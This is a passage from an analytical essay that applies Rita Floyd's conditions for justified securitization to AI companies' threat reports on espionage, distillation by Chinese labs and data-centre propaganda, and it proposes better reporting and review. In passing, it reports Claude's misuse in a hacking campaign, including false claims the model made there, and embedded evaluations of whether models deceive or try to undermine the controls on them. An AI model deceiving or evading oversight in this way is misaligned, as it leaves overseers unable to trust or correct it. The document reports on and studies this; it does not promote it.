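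### Floyd's five conditions

Rita Floyd tries to join the two in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She starts from just war theory, which asks when going to war is morally permissible, and asks the same about securitization. Floyd restated her five conditions in a symposium on the book, *The morality of security* (2022) by Floyd, Loader and colleagues:

1. **A real existential threat.** Something must endanger, with "a sufficiently high probability", the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
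2. **A referent object worth protecting.** It must serve basic human needs, and a state must also respect the needs of outsiders.
3. **A sincere intention.** Those who securitize must really mean to protect the thing they say is in danger.
4. **Proportionality.** The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and only protection from the threat counts as a good. Higher profits for American AI companies could not count in favour of a ban on their rivals.
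5. **A reasonable chance of success.** The measure must have a better chance of averting the threat than less harmful alternatives.

Meeting all five makes securitization permissible, not obligatory. The bar is high, and Floyd accepts that no real case may ever have cleared it.

This is much stricter than her account of when securitization succeeds, which allows lesser threats and ordinary measures. The book deals only with measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in normal times, because those most need justifying. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd also calls a securitization "merely" rhetorical when an audience accepts a claim of danger but nobody changes their behaviour. Much of the talk about Chinese propaganda and data centres is rhetorical in this sense.

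Loader, a criminologist at Oxford, welcomed the book because it asks critics of security talk to justify their suspicion. Scholars of "moral panics", or public overreactions to crime, also tend to imply that a response was excessive without showing what the right response would have been.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. In a thesis at Central European University, Rataj objects that judging a threat requires highly uncertain estimates of someone else's capabilities and intentions. Floyd judges the chance of success by the evidence available at the time, but she requires the threat to be real. On a strict reading, officials who act on good but mistaken evidence have no just cause. These difficulties are a reason to want better threat reports, but I don't think they justify giving up on asking whether threats are real.

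The second condition will persuade few Chinese officials. Floyd holds that only democratic states can be just referent objects, because only they protect people's need for autonomy. An American official could therefore justify exceptional measures to defend the American state, but a Chinese official could justify them at most to defend the Chinese people. Even if this standard is philosophically sound, it can't settle a dispute between the two governments because it rules one out in advance.

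### What the companies stand to gain

The companies have several interests that bear on the third condition. American firms such as Airbnb have been adopting cheap Chinese models, so restrictions on those models would send some customers back to American developers. A company that officials regard as part of the national defence may also win government contracts more easily and have more say over the rules it has to follow.

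*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes what the companies told the White House in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that a patchwork of AI rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that failing to meet AI's energy needs posed "serious risks to America's technological leadership".

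Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win a race. He thinks it fails even as a security policy, because leads in AI don't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

The conflict of interest is clearest in OpenAI's report on data centres. The company needs many of them, and the report covered foreigners who had joined the campaign against them. OpenAI handled this fairly well by calling the debate legitimate and saying that the foreigners' posts had failed, but it had an obvious reason to publish.

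Critics call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In response to Anthropic's espionage report, Yann LeCun accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, so he had a stake too. The espionage report recommended better detection and more sharing of threat information, not limits on open models. His worry fits the later campaign against Chinese models better, because many of those are open.

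LeCun's fear of too much regulation is compatible with Abiri's fear of too little, because a company can want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its competitors. One sign of self-interest is therefore whom a requested measure would bind. Federal pre-emption would free the company that asks for it from state laws. H.R. 8283, the distillation bill, would punish only foreigners. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to pace AI development, which would bind Anthropic as well. That makes self-interest a less likely explanation, although a leading company may also benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

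The desire for contracts is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, because a company that mainly wanted the Pentagon's money would hardly have refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose. Abiri's evidence fits Google better, since it quietly dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons and now says democracies should lead in AI.

Companies can also gain influence by explaining the technology to the people who regulate it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified over 15 hours, and an overwhelming majority represented the technology industry. Legislators who learned about AI this way may find a company's account of a threat plausible before they have read any evidence for it.

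### The charge of hypocrisy

AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Leach describes data scraped from the internet, copyrighted works and personal information. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Some people understandably have little sympathy when the same company complains that a rival has trained on Claude's answers.

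The companies' past conduct puts them in a poor position to complain that distillation takes something valuable without the owner's permission, but it is irrelevant to the claim that distillation is dangerous because it could give an army a model without safeguards. The companies and their allies weaken this security argument when they mix it with accusations of theft, because they invite a reply about copyright.

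### How Beijing answers

Chinese officials and state media have mostly attacked the motives behind the accusations. In March 2025, months before the espionage report, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) argued that Washington labels China a threat whenever a Chinese industry shows signs of taking the lead, and then suppresses that industry. It gave electric cars and batteries as earlier examples. This argument is close to a securitization analysis and has a familiar weakness, because the article mentioned American claims that Chinese companies had sought technology for military purposes but didn't discuss whether they were true.

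Fudan University (2026) was more measured. It wrote that Anthropic had "elevated the matter to the level of national security" and interpreted the White House's April memorandum as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests. A reader could accept that description and still believe that the copying took place.

The official denials contain little information, because a government that denies a report before reading it would presumably deny a true one too. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reported that Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to "accusations made without evidence" while saying he was not familiar with the report. Ten months later, the ministry responded in much the same way to the American agencies' advisory on distillation, a rejection covered in Stan's *China rejects the US distillation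 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the reports either, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

China's commerce ministry had better arguments. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, the ministry complained that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University). The dates partly support the ministry's point. Fable came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, but Fable was offline for 18 days in between, so the public could use it for less than three weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot might have added Fable's answers in a late stage of training,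 but it can't have built most of the model from them. The argument doesn't apply to older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, because many American companies distil Chinese models. It repeated the charge in September, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), where it called distillation a "neutral technical means". The comparison is only partly fair, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows others to distil it, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals to distil Claude. But the charge does apply to a bill that penalises foreigners for something American companies also do to one another.

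The translators pointed out that in July the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, though they fit together awkwardly. The ministry could have helped its case by addressing the fraudulent accounts, which no one defends as common practice.

Beijing also uses security language about AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. He thinks a similar sense of rivalry led Chinese regulators to drop a general licensing requirement for generative AI in 2023, although he admits that outsiders have to infer their reasons from public statements.

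### A motive is not a refutation

A warning is weaker evidence if the company issuing it profits from it, but that doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a company with nothing to gain would publish an alarming report 90 per cent of the time when a danger is serious and 30 per cent of the time when it is minor. A reader who began with even odds should, after seeing the report, think there is a 75 per cent chance that the danger is serious. If commercial interest raises the rate of alarming reports about minor dangers from 30 to 60 per cent, that chance falls to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a motive can make a report considerably weaker evidence of serious danger without making it evidence that the danger is minor.

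A company's motive also matters less for claims that other people can check, such as the file signatures in the Russian hotel case. It matters most for claims that depend on the company's word, such as Claude's share of the work in the espionage campaign.

Publishing a threat report also has drawbacks for the company. Customers learn that spies used the product, reporters write about it, and officials may ask why the company didn't stop them sooner. But a model's usefulness to a foreign intelligence service suggests that it is powerful, so admitting the misuse can also help promote the product.

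Some findings have no such benefit. Anthropic reported that Claude made false claims during the espionage campaign, which the Express Tribune noted may have limited the operation. OpenAI judged in 2024 that its model gave hackers only limited help. Both findings made the threat look smaller and the product look worse, so a company inventing threats for profit would have had little reason to include them. I think they are good evidence that the analysts were trying to get the facts right, although outsiders, who don't know what the companies left out, can't rule out that small confessions were included to make large claims more believable.

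Under Floyd's sincerity condition, a company can benefit from raising an alarm and still be sincere. Her concern is "agent-benefiting" securitization, in which the main beneficiary is whoever raises the alarm rather than the thing supposedly in danger. She treats private companies that ask for government action as making requests, so the intention that counts for an export control is mainly the government's. The companies' motives affect how far to trust the evidence, but whether a control is justified depends more on why officials adopt it. An administration that withholds a listing to keep trade talks calm may also impose one to gain an advantage in those talks.

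### Three cases

The table applies Floyd's conditions to three cases. Her conditions are for judging measures, not reports, so the first row gives the strongest measure in each case that the company took or that others used its findings to support.

| | Espionage report, November 2025 | Distillation claims, 2026 | Data-centre report, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest measure | Bans and new filters | Entity List entries and frozen assets, both only proposed | Sanctions on propaganda contractors, only proposed |
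| Real existential threat? | Not shown; a handful of confirmed intrusions | Not shown; depends on several unproven steps | No; hardly anyone saw the posts |
| Worth protecting? | Yes: the organisations attacked and the people who rely on them | Yes for a democratic state, no for a company's lead | Yes for public debate; data centres only as a means |
| Sincere intention? | Probably | Mixed for the companies; hard to judge for officials | Probably, though OpenAI needs data centres |
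| Proportionate? | Yes, because the measures were mild | Unclear; China has threatened countermeasures | Not for sanctions |
| Better than milder measures? | These were the milder measures | Doubtful; Zhipu was listed and still used Claude | No; OpenAI had already banned the accounts |

None of the three meets the first condition, so on Floyd's theory none of them would justify an exceptional measure. The distillation claims come closest. Just Security supports them with American intelligence agencies' judgement that China almost certainly aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But even if the United States lost that rank, its survival and character would not necessarily be at risk. The claims would meet the condition only if someone showed that copied answers gave a hostile army or a terrorist group the means to do enormous harm.

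Floyd gives no figure for a "sufficiently high probability", but other fields have been more specific. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he compared to the routine risks of life. Starr believed that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military uses of AI, where they accuse the industry of making that decision itself. A company does the same on a small scale when it reports a propaganda campaign and also tells readers how worried to be.

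A government can still act when a case fails Floyd's test. Her conditions don't apply to filters, advisories or identity checks, which few people consider outrageous. Two of her critics in the symposium, Paul Roe and Fiona de Londras, saw this as a gap because much security policy consists of such everyday measures. Floyd agreed that everyday policy needs its own ethics and suggested that fair procedure and the audience's consent would be more important there. Nearly all American technology policy is of this kind. Listing a laboratory that used stolen credit cards to access Claude could be reasonable as an ordinary penalty, provided the laboratory can see and answer the evidence.

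### The danger of reacting too late

The Copenhagen School preferred desecuritization, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to manage risks instead of naming enemies. Some threats grow while people discuss them, which is a problem for both positions. Floyd thinks the Covid-19 pandemic unsettled the view that desecuritization is morally superior, because lockdowns saved lives. In *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that securitization can even become a duty, but only as a last resort and only if it would be permissible.

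The AI case offers some support for the worry about delay. Some critics dismissed the espionage report as marketing, but by Anthropic's account the methods it described had spread widely by the following September. Defenders who had waited for proof would have lost most of a year. But they needed better detection and shared indicators, which are ordinary measures they could adopt without anyone declaring an emergency.

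How long it is safe to wait depends mostly on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI could have taken another month over the data-centre report without much loss. A dangerous virus can't be recalled, so even a small chance that one of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases was working on a weapon justifies checking who they are. An identity check is also easy to reverse if it turns out to be unnecessary. This reasoning supports early mild measures much more strongly than early severe ones.

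Loader doubts that anyone will work through Floyd's conditions in a crisis, when people are demanding speed. The 90 minutes that Washington gave Anthropic in June left little time to consider ethics. Floyd replied to Loader that governments usually have longer. In Britain, a fortnight passed between the first advice to stay at home with symptoms and the legal lockdown. She also hopes that well-known principles would restrain officials even when time is short, as the laws of war sometimes do. That would require agreement on the principles beforehand, and none exists for AI.

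Risk-based framing can also be too slow. H.R. 8283 still had not become law seven months after the committee's vote. But fear doesn't necessarily make governments regulate sooner. If Abiri is right, fear of China makes them less willing to regulate their own developers, so threat-based framing can delay precautions that would protect people from misuse. His evidence comes from 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for binding rules, so the argument now applies less to that company.

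Ending an emergency is difficult too. Floyd says officials should drop emergency measures as soon as the threat has passed, announce publicly that they have done so, and try to repair the damage. Loader warns that things seldom return to how they were, since officials find new uses for powers they already have. The controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days and ended publicly, but Anthropic's promises to the government have no announced end.

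### What better reports would contain

Most of the weaknesses in threat reports are fairly easy to fix. The simplest fix is to add a denominator. Along with the number of accounts it banned and the number it left out of the report, a company could publish how many it investigated and roughly how many people used the model. This wouldn't tell attackers how the filters work. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, since nobody can count the misuse that the company missed, but readers could at least distinguish a rise in abuse from a rise in enforcement.

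Companies should also state their confidence in each part of an attribution and use the same words in the summary as in the case study. The intelligence directive already defines "likely" and "very likely", and adopting its definitions would take little time. Confidence grades can give false precision, because "high confidence" sounds scientific even when it is one analyst's hunch. Adding a sentence on the best rival explanation would therefore be more useful than giving the grade alone.

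Companies should put policy requests in a separate document from their findings. Starr's division of labour is too strict here, since a company that has watched an attack may well know what would have stopped it and should say so. But readers should be able to accept the findings without accepting a chip policy. The separate document could state what the company would gain from the measure, as medical researchers do when a drug maker pays for their work. Anthropic could have published its February evidence on distillation one week and its argument for chip controls the next. Newspapers would probably have reported the two together anyway, but officials and judges could have cited the evidence without the policy argument.

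### Could embedded evaluators check them?

None of these remedies lets an outsider see the logs, but a trusted reviewer could see them. Both companies have recently begun letting outside researchers work in-house. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would get access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

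Their announced work concerns the companies' own models, not outsiders who misuse them. Anthropic wants METR to assess its models and safety practices. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI also lists safeguards and monitoring systems among the subjects for review, and a reviewer of those might examine how the company detects abuse. But neither company appears to have asked anyone to check the attributions or statistics in its threat reports.

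In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example of independent review, the reviewers could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they have to take on trust, which they could not do with the espionage report.

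NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's version is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of reviewers but wrote that the arrangement didn't meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Accenture, a consulting firm, and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A reviewer with that much invested alongside a company may find it harder than a non-profit would to embarrass that company.

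A review of threat reports would need different people, such as professional intrusion investigators, and strict rules to protect the users whose conversations they read. The review could be small. If a reviewer picked 60 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study at random and found that the company had described them all correctly, the reviewer could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the descriptions were wrong. (If 5 per cent were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 60 would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 per cent.) Checking a single large case, such as the espionage campaign, would take longer because the reviewer would have to see the evidence for the attribution as well as the logs.

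The reviewer would also need to see a report before publication, while the company can still correct it. As far as is known, Anthropic has promised this early access only to government officials, who are among the people its reports are meant to persuade.
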